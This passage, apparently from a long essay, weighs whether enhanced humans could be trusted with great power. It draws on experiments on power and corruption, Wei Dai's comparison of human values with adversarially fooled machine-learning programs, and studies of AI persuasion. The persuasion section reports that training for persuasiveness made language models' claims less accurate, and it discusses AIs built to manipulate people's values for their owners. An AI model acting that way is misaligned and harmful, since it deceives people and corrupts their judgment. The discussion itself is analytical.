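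The account has several difficulties. Humans did most of their evolving in hunter-gatherer bands, which seem to have been fairly equal, and whose members kept any one man from rising far above the rest. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his story would need retelling to fit such bands. The facts also may not require a special adaptation. Power is useful for almost any purpose, so people would want it even if evolution had never favoured chiefs. And a person with ordinary selfish wishes will do more to satisfy them when she can.

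A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a later discussion of the first post, proposes another mechanism. Rulers have ideas at random and believe they are doing good because the people around them say so. The commenter points out that this could lead a ruler to do almost anything, whereas evolved exploitation should lead to a short list of abuses, such as taking many sexual partners. Rulers have often had harems and given jobs to their sons, which fits the evolutionary account but fits ordinary selfishness with more opportunity equally well. Disastrous projects that benefited nobody, including the ruler, fit the flattery account better. Flattery would also call for a different remedy, and the commenter praises the institution of an official opposition.

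To support the evolutionary account over these rivals, researchers would have to find people who sincerely expected to rule well, give them power, and show that their wishes changed by more than self-interest and flattery can explain. No experiment described below does this, so the account is plausible but not established. Yudkowsky's advice is better supported than his evolutionary claim, because anyone who stands to gain from a conclusion has reason to check it with people who don't, whatever the origin of the bias.

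### Experiments with leaders and money

Observing real rulers cannot show whether power made them worse, because corrupt people may have been more likely to seek it. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did so in two experiments with students at a Swiss business school, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

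In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 478 students and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money between herself and her followers, who were in the same room and had no say. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. She could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take another 50 so that the follower lost 60. The researchers called the second choice antisocial because it made the group poorer as well as less equal, but they didn't use that word with the students.

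Leaders' power varied in two ways. They had either one follower or three, and some had the option to take an extra 150 points, which reduced their followers' combined total by 180. The predicted chance that a leader would make an antisocial choice was 39 per cent with one follower and no extra option. It rose to 61 per cent with three followers, to 59 per cent with one follower and the extra option, and to 78 per cent with both.

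So randomly chosen people took more for themselves when they had more power, which is good evidence that selection cannot be the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that power changed anyone's values, because the conditions also changed how much each follower lost. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Someone unwilling to hurt any one person badly might refuse the points with one follower and take them with three, without any change in her values.

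The second experiment measured whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anybody knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent said the default, 16 per cent the generous option, and 3 per cent the antisocial one. The researchers announced these results to everyone, then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All the leaders started with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more, and in the third stage the same 72 also got the option of taking 150 points.

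Among leaders who had not recommended the antisocial option, 47 per cent of those with low power never chose it during the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with high power. Low-power leaders behaved about the same throughout, while high-power leaders became more selfish. Their predicted chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 per cent when they got more followers, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. It then rose to 39 per cent when they got the more profitable option.

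Whether this counts as a change in values depends on how guilt works. Bendahan and colleagues assume that a leader's satisfaction is

*L* + *l* × *x* − *g*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is how far she shifts the division in her own favour, and *l* is what she gains for each unit of *x*. The group accepts shifts up to *n*. Each unit beyond that adds an amount *g* to her guilt, and *g* shrinks as her power *p* grows. If *g* stayed the same, a leader who refused to take 50 points would also refuse to take 150, since her gain and her guilt would increase together. On this model, the leaders who gave in during the third stage must have started to care less about the rule.

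But guilt may not grow with the amount. Suppose that breaking the rule at all bothers a leader as much as losing 100 points would. She will then refuse to break it for 50 points but agree to for 150, though her values are the same in both cases. On this interpretation, the experiment happened to offer enough to outweigh her guilt. Both interpretations support premise 2, but they differ on the remedy. A government could keep temptations small if it thinks guilt is fixed, but if it thinks power wears guilt away, it would also have to worry about what happens over time.

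*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), a later experiment with a similar design, suggests that power both changes people and gives them more opportunity to act selfishly. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way about moral questions, which looks like a change in the person. Having more ways to divide the money enabled leaders to act in their own interest, which looks more like opportunity.

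### Whether some people resist

Power can affect people differently depending on their moral identity, which is roughly how much being a moral person matters to their picture of themselves. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues studied this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), using a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. In both, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one were less likely to. Feeling powerful also made people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision, and people with a weak one less aware of it.

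If this is right, "power corrupts" is false as a general statement, because power would make some people better. A government could then improve the panel a good deal by choosing members with a strong moral identity. But the result concerns the experience of power, and people can feel powerful without having much control over anyone. Bendahan and colleagues criticise many earlier experiments for asking participants only to imagine or remember having power, which may lead them to behave as they think the researchers expect.

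Their own results are less encouraging about good character. They gave the students a personality test several weeks before the second experiment. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of additional power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a committee selecting leaders for their character would need to know which trait to look for, and these studies support different answers.

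The effect of power on the growth of antisocial choices was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism might explain this, with power increasing people's sense of entitlement most when their testosterone is high. Even leaders with low testosterone behaved worse when they had more power, so screening leaders for the hormone, though possible in principle, would not eliminate the effect.

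### Rich people as a substitute for powerful people

Some of the best-known evidence concerns social class. In 2012 Paul Piff, Dacher Keltner and colleagues reported that people of higher class behaved less ethically. For part of this work, students stood at junctions in Berkeley and recorded which drivers gave way. Mercedes drivers were about four times as likely to cut in front of another car as drivers of battered old Fords and Dodges, according to a magazine account reposted in Hot Air's *Does power really corrupt?* (2016).

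The study provides little evidence about premise 2. An expensive car is an imperfect sign of wealth, and wealth is an imperfect sign of power over others. The cars also were not assigned at random, so people who were already selfish may be more likely to get rich or buy a Mercedes.

Later work has also cast doubt on the broader claim about class. Martin Korndörfer, Stefan Schmukle and Boris Egloff tried to reproduce earlier Berkeley findings that richer people are less generous, using large representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. In eight studies published in 2015, they mostly found the reverse. In samples of about 4,000 to 32,000 people, those of higher class were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their income. They also volunteered more, and in an economic game with 1,421 players they were more trusting and more trustworthy towards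 strangers.

Much of this evidence is self-reported and none of it concerns driving, so it doesn't directly overturn the observations at the junctions. But it does make it unsafe to infer from those observations that privilege makes people selfish. The experiments that randomly assigned people control over others are much better evidence, even though the sums were small.

### Who wants power in the first place

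Random assignment removes the influence of people's ambitions, but governments rarely fill powerful posts at random. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), Hanna and Wang examined whether dishonest people are more likely to want government jobs. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and record the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. An honest student would score 147 points on average. The median student reported 164, and about a third reported totals that fewer than 1% of honest students would reach.

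Students who reported scores above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That comparison is only weakly significant, but the relationship is clearer across the whole range of scores, where an increase of one standard deviation went with a rise of 4.2 percentage points. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want government work.

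Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize, to find out whether lying about dice is related to corruption. Inspectors had been making surprise visits to the nurses' health centres for about two years. Nurses with above-median scores were roughly seven percentage points more likely to be wrongly absent from work. The dice scores were therefore related to conduct in a real job, though a nurse who skips work has little power over anyone.

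The nurses also illustrate how hard it is to tell the explanations apart outside the laboratory. Those who had worked longer for the government reported higher scores, perhaps because years in the service had made them less honest or because the honest ones had left. Nurses who had spent longer at the same health centre reported lower scores, and Hanna and Wang suggest that dishonest staff may be better at getting transferred to attractive posts. Because the nurses did only one round of dice rolls, their scores cannot be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

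In Denmark, Barfort and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the more honest students drawn to public service. Hanna and Wang's model of job choice offers a way to reconcile the two results. A person prefers the government if

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*),

where *k* is the official salary and *f*(*A*) is what someone of ability *A* could earn privately. The term *g* is what she gets from the job besides the salary. It grows with her wish to serve the public, *P*, and with her willingness to take bribes, *C*. Where officials can easily take bribes, dishonest people have an extra reason to apply. Where they can't, as is mostly true in Denmark, that reason disappears and the wish to serve matters more. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. But the pair of results does count against the idea that people who want official power are always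 worse than the rest.

On this model, the panel's rules would affect who applies. Lasting power is useful to anybody who wants something badly, including idealists who would accept almost any means to bring about their preferred future. People who want to exploit a seat would gain little from one with an ordinary salary, public scrutiny and no control over money or weapons. Choosing members by lot would remove this self-selection, but they would still face the temptations of the job, as the randomly chosen Swiss leaders did.

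Selecting people for ability may not do much to select for honesty either. Hanna and Wang found no relation between students' cheating and their scores on tests of memory and arithmetic, and concluded that recruiting the most able applicants would not change how honest the civil service is. The students' abilities were all within the normal human range, so the finding doesn't show whether much greater intelligence would affect honesty.

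### From small power to great power

The leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned $59 on average and held power for 15 decisions, while the twelve might decide who gets to live in other solar systems. We know of no rule for extrapolating from the first case to the second. The effect of power may level off once a person has all she wants, or it may keep growing as she has more to gain and less to fear. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also couldn't detect a change in values that takes ten years.

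The experiments could overstate the danger as well as understate it, because the laboratory was in some ways an easy place to behave badly. Leaders were anonymous, barely knew what their choices meant to the followers, and divided money nobody had earned. A panel member whose name is on every decision, and who can see its effects on people, may feel more responsible than a student choosing between numbered options.

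History has examples of much greater power, but none cleanly tests whether power corrupts. Most rulers gained power by competing for it, so their conduct reflects the kind of people who win such competitions. Hereditary monarchs are a partial exception because they inherited their power. Many ruled terribly, including the Roman emperor Commodus, who inherited the empire from Marcus Aurelius, so ambition cannot explain all abuse of power. But these heirs had grown up among flatterers and rivals, so their conduct doesn't show what happens when a decent adult suddenly becomes powerful.

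Past rulers also depended on soldiers to obey them, officials to collect taxes and nobles not to replace them. Some of what looks like corruption was done to keep these supporters loyal, and even a ruler with good intentions had to do it. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a panel in control of them would not need anyone's support, so this cause of bad conduct would largely disappear. But the change would also remove one of the main restraints on rulers, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. History could therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate how badly such a panel would behave, and I know of no way to tell which effect would be larger.

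### Testing people before they hold power

Supporters of enhancement hope to choose people who are known to be kind. Years of good conduct rule out people who cannot control themselves or don't care what others think, but they are weak evidence of how someone would behave with lasting power. A scientist may be honest with colleagues because she values honesty, or because she needs their cooperation and fears being caught, and her colleagues would see the same behaviour in either case.

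A test that most people pass may accomplish little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 per cent of candidates would abuse lasting power. A committee examines everyone's past conduct, and 98 per cent of the trustworthy candidates pass. So do 90 per cent of the others, because they have had good reasons to behave. Of those who pass, 38 per cent would still abuse power, and the chance that all twelve members of a panel chosen from them are trustworthy is about 1 in 300. If a far better test passed only 10 per cent of the untrustworthy candidates, the share of those passing who would abuse power would fall to about 6 per cent, but it would still be more likely than not that at least one of the twelve would do so.

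Real tests may do better or worse than this, and the Indian study suggests which ones are useful. The dice task predicted which nurses would skip work. Direct questions about bribery and success predicted neither that nor the nurses' dice scores. Hanna and Wang suspect that people can too easily give the desired answer to such questions. The dice task worked because nobody could prove that any particular person had lied, so cheating felt safe. It may work less well on enhanced candidates, who would have a strong reason to work out what the committee was measuring.

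A committee could instead give candidates a little real power and see what they do with it. This is a better test than an interview and would catch some people who already wish to exploit others, but it is less likely to catch people whom greater power would change. Bendahan and colleagues found no clear sign that the leaders who had behaved badly with one follower were also the ones whom extra power affected most. A candidate who knows the committee is testing her for a larger prize also has a reason to behave well until she receives it. The committee cannot test the situation that matters most, in which nobody can remove her, because it would have no way to end the trial if she failed.

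The difficulty is smaller if the twelve only do technical work, since others can keep checking them and dismiss anyone who cheats, without having to predict how they would behave unsupervised. A panel that judges what is valuable falls somewhere in between. Its members may command nobody, but they gain power when people defer to their verdicts, and Acton thought great men were usually bad "even when they exercise influence and not authority". Members could come to enjoy the deference and resent being contradicted. Others could observe their conduct while the government was still free to ignore their advice, but that would not show how they would behave if the government had to follow it.

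## Whether human values withstand manipulation and new situations

Twelve kind people who never abused their position could still judge badly if someone talked them into a false conclusion, or if they faced questions that nothing in their lives had prepared them for. Premise 3 of the objection concerns these two dangers. It matters most for a panel that judges what is valuable, because its judgment is all it has to offer.

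The argument for the premise rests mainly on Dai's comparison between people and machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Experiments have also tested how easily AI persuades people, though they measure opinions and donations, not values.

### The comparison with machine learning

*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an image-labelling program that correctly identified a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence. After someone made a barely visible change to the picture, the program labelled it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. The altered picture is an adversarial input, meaning one chosen to make a mind judge wrongly. Such programs can also fail without an attack because of distributional shift, which occurs when their inputs differ from those they were trained on.

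Dai points out that nobody designed the human mind with much foresight, and that it seems to consist partly of modules that learn from experience much as these programs do. He therefore sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the same weaknesses. He suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations. If so, they may leave that region because the world changes, or because somebody looks for a situation outside it and leads them there.

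Deliberate search can make a very rare weakness easy to exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one argument in a million would convince a panel member of something false and harmful. If she hears ten new arguments a day, chosen at random, she will on average go more than 270 years before she meets one of them. An AI that could try a billion arguments on an accurate simulation of her would find about a thousand, and it would need to send her only one. Even a long and genuine record of good judgment would therefore be weak evidence of how she would fare against such an AI.

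Dai worries that even an AI that isn't hostile might in effect search for adversarial inputs when it tries to find out what its user likes best, because the option she approves of most strongly, out of a vast number, may be one she is wrong about. This is extremal Goodhart inside a single person, with her approval as the measure and her considered values as the goal. He also worries that helpful AIs could put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or offer them pleasures they cannot resist.

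Paul Christiano, who was then developing one of the main approaches to making AI follow its users' intentions, asked what the comparison adds to the fact that people behave badly in some situations. He accepted that fact, and even thought that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he expected the problem's details and the available remedies to be quite different from those for software vulnerabilities. Dai answered that the comparison had made him distrust humans far more.

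Christiano's question points to a gap in the comparison, which gives a reason to suspect that the region of sound judgment is small but does not measure it. Attackers also have an advantage against programs, because they can often copy a program, run it millions of times and inspect its internal workings, and nobody can do this to a living brain. They could do it to a brain emulation, so enhancing people digitally would make them vulnerable in much the same way as programs. Someone who stole a copy of an emulated panel member could rehearse a conversation with it until it ended as they wished, and then have that conversation with the original.

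### A game that contains minds

Dai's best example of a new situation involves no attacker. A person is playing a game on a very powerful computer, some time in the future, when she discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. He asks whether she may

- shut the game down;
- shut it down if she first saves its state;
- save it and shut it down with no plan ever to resume it;
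- shut it down without saving, if she could recreate the same creatures from the number that started the program, whether or not she plans to;
- shut it down if other copies of the game, with the same creatures, will keep running elsewhere in the galaxy;
- shut down one of two identical copies on the same computer.

He also asks what she owes the creatures in general. For example, she may have a duty to prevent their suffering, or to give them happier lives than they would have had without her.

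Ordinary feelings about killing give no clear answers here. When a human dies, her experiences stop and never resume, and nobody has a copy of her. These facts have always occurred together, so people never had to decide which of them makes killing wrong. In the game, they can occur separately. If the player saves a creature and later resumes it, the creature has missed nothing it could notice. If she never resumes it, it will never experience anything again, even though it could in theory be recovered. Stopping one of two identical copies destroys no information, but it may halve the number of minds having those experiences.

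The player can't escape the problem by leaving the game on to be safe. Dai notes that if it is permissible to stop the game, running it for ever wastes resources that could have created more value elsewhere.

Another forum user tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. Aaronson would treat deleting the last copy of an emulated person as murder, because it deprives society of something irreplaceable. On this principle, the player may not simply switch the game off, but she may save and stop it if there is some chance that it will resume. She may delete identical copies if she needs the resources, though probably not just for fun. How the principle applies to the starting number is unclear, because that depends on what counts as unique.

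Dai replied with two imaginary cases. In the first, the universe contains only two isolated computers, each with one creature inside. One creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so by this principle it loses nothing irreplaceable and may press the button. In the second, it can read everything the other creature knows and feels, and the other is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Now the principle forbids pressing the button, because valuable knowledge would disappear, and gives the suffering no weight. The other user answered that he had offered the principle only for realistic cases.

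Dai thinks the creatures' own experiences ought to matter. He tentatively thinks it is acceptable for the player to stop the game if the creatures' remaining lives would contain more bad than good, unless their value to society makes up for it. If their lives would be good, saving the game and never resuming it might wrong them by depriving them of a future. He says he is really unsure about all of this.

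The exchange is a fair sample of what the panel would have to do, and it shows moral reasoning working quite well. One person proposed a principle, another found cases where it gave appalling answers, and both learned something about what it leaves out. But Dai rejected the principle because of his intuitions about lone creatures in an otherwise empty universe, a situation about as far from ordinary life as the game is. People reasoning about new situations therefore still rely on intuitions that may be unreliable there, though they can compare some of these intuitions with others and with cases they understand better.

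Dai has suggested a way to protect human judges from situations they can't handle. Designers could give an AI a goal that refers to the conclusions of idealised humans, such as brain emulations living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, out of reach of manipulators. Running these idealised humans would take too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from real people as a stand-in. Shah, whose main objection comes below, said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from afar. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Shah accepted most of this, but said they might refuse a very unpleasant experience even if they needed it to decide well for people who would go through it.

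### Gut feeling against reflection

Dai had called moral and philosophical reflection one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A forum user who writes as cousin_it countered that reflection is the danger and low-level instinct is the safety check. In his example, a person concludes from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai pointed to the game in reply and argued that gut feelings developed from a narrow range of experience, so nobody should trust them outside it. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong but thought the only remedy was to learn to reflect better.

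In the mass killing example, only the theory used to justify the killing is new, while in the game the act itself is new. Gut feeling may therefore be right to overrule any argument for a familiar kind of harm, however clever the argument is. A panel could adopt a rule that it will never recommend killing or torturing large numbers of people, and could treat any persuasive argument for doing so as a sign that something has gone wrong. This rule would protect the panel against some of the worst errors in history, but would not help it decide what to do with the game.

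Dai later came to think that intuition and explicit reasoning are safety checks for each other. When they disagree, a person feels confused, which is a sign that she should slow down. How well this works depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses one harmful proposal in ten. If their errors are independent, only one harmful proposal in a hundred gets past both. If the same wish leads both to miss the same proposals, one in ten still gets through.

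He acknowledges that both checks can be wrong in the same direction, because people often reason towards what they already want to believe. Someone can also be so confident in one check that it overrides the other. He thinks the checks protect people from other humans much of the time, and suggests that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be examples of their failure. He doubts that they would hold against a much stronger persuader. Even when they work, they produce confusion rather than an answer, and it isn't clear what someone confused about her own values can safely do.

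Some experimental evidence supports distrusting deliberate thought. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) lists tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, such as recognising a logical inconsistency or judging how far a glass of water can tilt. None of the tasks concerns values, so they are evidence only that thinking something through does not always improve on an immediate response.

### Whether explicit reasoning is the exception

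Rohin Shah, who gave the talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, told Dai that the analogy with machines was weaker than it seemed. He fully expected people's quick value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside present environments. But people can also reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know and don't know, and he thought these abilities should help them notice when an input is misleading them.

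Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he thought it could be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of humans, those especially good at it, would ever reach them. He also expected that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments would act as adversarial inputs to reasoning. Shah agreed on balance, but added in humans' favour that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very far from the one in which people evolved, whereas the program that mislabelled a picture as guacamole failed on an image almost identical to ones it had learned from.

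Shah's point is strongest for questions of fact. Physicists reason successfully about the insides of stars, which their ancestors never had to think about, but they could use observations to find their mistakes. The player cannot learn from any observation that she should have kept the game running. The record of explicit reasoning is therefore good evidence that enhanced people could do the technical job in unfamiliar territory, but much weaker evidence that they could judge unfamiliar questions of value. Dai's remark about the small fraction of good reasoners counts against trusting humans in general, but it is also a reason to hand such questions to carefully chosen people, as long as someone can recognise who reasons well about values. Whether greater intelligence would make enhanced people harder to fool is a separate question.

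### Whether values can be wrong at all

When the program labels a cat as guacamole, it is wrong because the picture shows a cat. One commenter asked Dai what human values could be wrong about. The commenter said that a person's values are the standard for the purposes of alignment, and that anyone who believes in an objective morality should align AI with that instead.

Dai did not know how to state the idea formally, but his intuition was that our values make sense only in a small part of the space of possibilities. Elsewhere, he thought, they behave more or less randomly, and random behaviour is not what someone really values. The commenter disagreed. He would expect to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations, not to rank them at random. If somebody then persuaded him to prefer one, he would probably have learned a fact about it rather than changed his values.

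This led Dai to refine his view and guess that people's values apply to their mental models of the world rather than directly to the world, so someone who can't model a situation can't evaluate it. But a person can also form a false model. Dai suggests that many ineffective charities work like adversarial inputs to the part of the mind that estimates how much we are helping. If a donor gives because of a touching photograph and her money achieves almost nothing, she has made a mistake by her own standard, and she would say so if she saw the figures. Such cases are an answer to the commenter's objection that doesn't rely on objective morality.

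It is harder to say what has gone wrong when manipulation changes the values a person would use to judge it. Suppose a woman joins a cult and comes to value its leader's glory for its own sake. By her new values, the change was an improvement. One test is whether she would have agreed to the process beforehand if she had known how it worked. This would condemn conversions that depend on lies and isolation, but it would also condemn some moral progress, since a slave-owner might have refused to read a book if he knew it would turn him against slavery.

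Dai relies on the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one she has only because a cosmic ray struck her brain. Dai considers values that come from random extrapolation closer to the cosmic ray case. People with different values may well disagree about which changes count as corruption.

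Another reader argued that if humans can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, nobody can solve the problem. The reader added that if humans can identify them, as people do when they see that social media has addicted them, then their complete values were never at fault, and an AI that models people accurately will be equally safe. The second half of this argument doesn't account for how long recognition can take or how little it sometimes helps. People keep scrolling when they know they should stop, and they leave cults after giving away their savings. A panel with lasting power might likewise recognise its error only after doing something irreversible.

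### Moral beliefs and social standing

Dai argues in *Morality is Scary* (December 2021) that people's values can also drift without any attacker or strange new technology. He worries that many AI researchers picture people as aware of their moral confusion and eager to reason their way out of it, when only a small minority are. He quotes Carlsmith as one of that minority. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself, with unlimited time and patience, that can travel anywhere and see how real other people's lives are. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

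Dai contrasts this with Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which he thinks accurately describes how morality works in most people. In Storr's account, people adopt and display moral beliefs largely to gain status in their group. In a community whose members mildly prefer simple living, for example, the most frugal member wins admiration, so anyone who wants to be admired has to be a little more frugal. After some decades, the community may regard ordinary comfort as wicked, though no argument established this. If the first admired member had been unusually brave instead of frugal, the community might have ended up glorifying war. An AI that extrapolated the members' values would have to decide whether to continue the contest or undo it.

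This makes it hard to decide who the panel should talk to. Dai suggested that explicit reasoning might succeed through long discussion with friendly people. But people also compete for approval in friendly discussions, and twelve brilliant people who talked mainly to one another could come to admire whoever held the most daring view.

One user on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that writers who explain behaviour by status rarely define it or cite evidence. The same user warned that the theory can become impossible to refute, because its supporters count talk about status as confirmation and silence about it as self-deception. A belief that arose from competition for status could also still be true. Scientists compete for prestige and still make discoveries, because experimental results strongly influence who gains it. A group that admired people for finding flaws in its favourite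 moral arguments might improve its morality in the same way. Competition for status is most worrying where the group alone decides what counts as a good argument.

### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai expects a world with many powerful AIs working for owners who would gain if other people's values changed. He thinks attacking people's values is easier than defending them, because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the intended values or started acting in ways that benefit the attacker. An AI can learn from this clear signal by trying a thousand approaches and keeping those that work.

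A defender has no comparable signal. An AI that protects a panel member from manipulation has to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, and both may change her mind about something important. It can't rely on tone, because a speech against cruelty may appeal to emotion and be entirely right. Checking whether statements are true isn't enough either, because a manipulator may use only true statements, carefully chosen. The defender could block every message from outside, including messages from other humans whom an AI might be using as mouthpieces, but the member would then lose much of what could improve her values.

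In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, Dai writes that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. He thinks a solution may take at least several decades, judging by progress in comparable fields.

The commenter who had asked what values could be wrong about also wondered whether a person's own AI could simply protect her values. The commenter reasoned that if she thinks it wrong to corrupt people's values, an AI that shares her values will avoid doing so, and will be much better than she is at seeing the danger. Dai replied that other people may not care about the problem, and that some AIs would care only as much as their users do. Even his own AI might face choices it couldn't settle without asking him, when asking could itself corrupt his values. It might be so cautious that it did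 nothing or chose badly, or it might not be cautious enough and change his values despite trying hard not to.

Dai also thinks dogmatic people have an advantage in resisting manipulation. Someone who is sure that the universe should serve the glory of his god doesn't think he needs moral development, so he can tell his AI to block anything that might change his mind. Dai can't do this, because he believes he still has a lot to learn. A committee that chose panel members for their openness to argument would therefore be choosing people who are easier to manipulate, but if it chose people nobody could sway, it might get fanatics. Dai admits that he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, especially if that person was trying to manipulate him. If people who worry about manipulation can be willing to use it, the panel should expect the same from people who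 worry less.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

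The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the 87 best lay performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat every group. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

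| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters used more facts than before, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans was higher than the estimate for AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

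AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Defenders can limit an AI's speed and message length without deciding whether its argument is honest, which avoids the hardest part of Dai's problem. A panel could require every AI addressing it to write short messages at a human pace. However, the limit would also slow down honest arguments, and it would only reduce the AI's persuasiveness to that of world-class debaters, who also changed people's opinions substantially.

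The experiment also illustrates Dai's asymmetry. The researchers could measure persuasion by subtracting one rating from another, but the ratings don't show whether a participant was manipulated or learned something. If the AI gave her accurate, relevant facts she had not known, changing her mind was the reasonable response, and the result would be evidence that her judgment works.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, gives some reason to think this account is incomplete. In its three experiments, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. Both had more effect than tailoring the messages to the individual. The methods that made the models more persuasive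 also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI trained only on whether people change their minds may therefore learn to make false claims, even if nobody asked it to lie.

### From opinions to values

A person can change her opinion of a policy without changing her values. Suppose someone opposes a new railway because she thinks it will harm wildlife. If an AI convinces her that the railway will help wildlife by replacing car journeys, she will support it out of the same concern for wildlife. Most of the shifts in these experiments could be of this kind. To show that her values had changed, a researcher would need to find that she now cared less about wildlife in other decisions too, including ones the conversation didn't cover.

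Donations are better evidence than ratings in one respect, because they cost people money. In the last of the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. But most people already think it good to help children in danger. A donor may have acted on a value she had long held, or she may have given to end an awkward conversation politely.

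Participants gave their new ratings right after the conversation, while the arguments were fresh and before they had heard the other side's reply. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to one of the models remained a month later. Neither study followed people for years or tried to change their deepest values. Sustained pressure in cults can change some people's deepest values, but those members chose to join and stay, and many people who try a cult soon leave.

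The participants were also members of the public, with little reason to defend their opinion of a policy. A panel member would know that people wanted to mislead her, and she could take a month to reply and consult colleagues. Prior knowledge may also help a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, though this comparison doesn't measure how well either group resisted persuasion. But a persuader who cared about the fate of a galaxy would not stop after 14 minutes. He could study a member for years and try to influence her through her friends, her advisers and the AI systems she used for research.

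How much harm a successful deception would do depends on the job. If someone fooled a member of the technical panel into accepting a faulty design, outside experts could still find the fault without knowing who had deceived her or why. If someone gradually persuaded a panel of moral judges that software minds don't matter, outsiders would see twelve thoughtful people change their minds after long discussion, just as they would if the panel had made a moral discovery.

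## Whether greater intelligence makes people more trustworthy

Premise 4 is that enhancement does not repair the faults described in the first three premises, and that it enlarges their effects. Enhancement could enlarge those effects even if it left a person's character unchanged, because a more capable person can do more damage with the same faults. But enhancement may repair some faults and not others. For example, someone could become much harder to fool but no more willing to give up power.

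### The claim that smarter people would correct themselves

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an alchemist who believes he can turn lead into gold with a physicist who knows how to do it by knocking particles out of lead nuclei. They think believing and knowing ought to feel different, so that a careful enough person could tell them apart. The alchemists could not, and scientists still cling to favourite theories until experiments force them to give them up. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a shortcoming of present humans that greater ability might correct. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, as a sign that some people already do far better than most.

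Their hope that people somewhat beyond Einstein's level would catch themselves rationalising is a claim about calibration. A well-calibrated person is right about nine times in ten when she feels 90 per cent sure. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident, and if they expected a design to work, it would.

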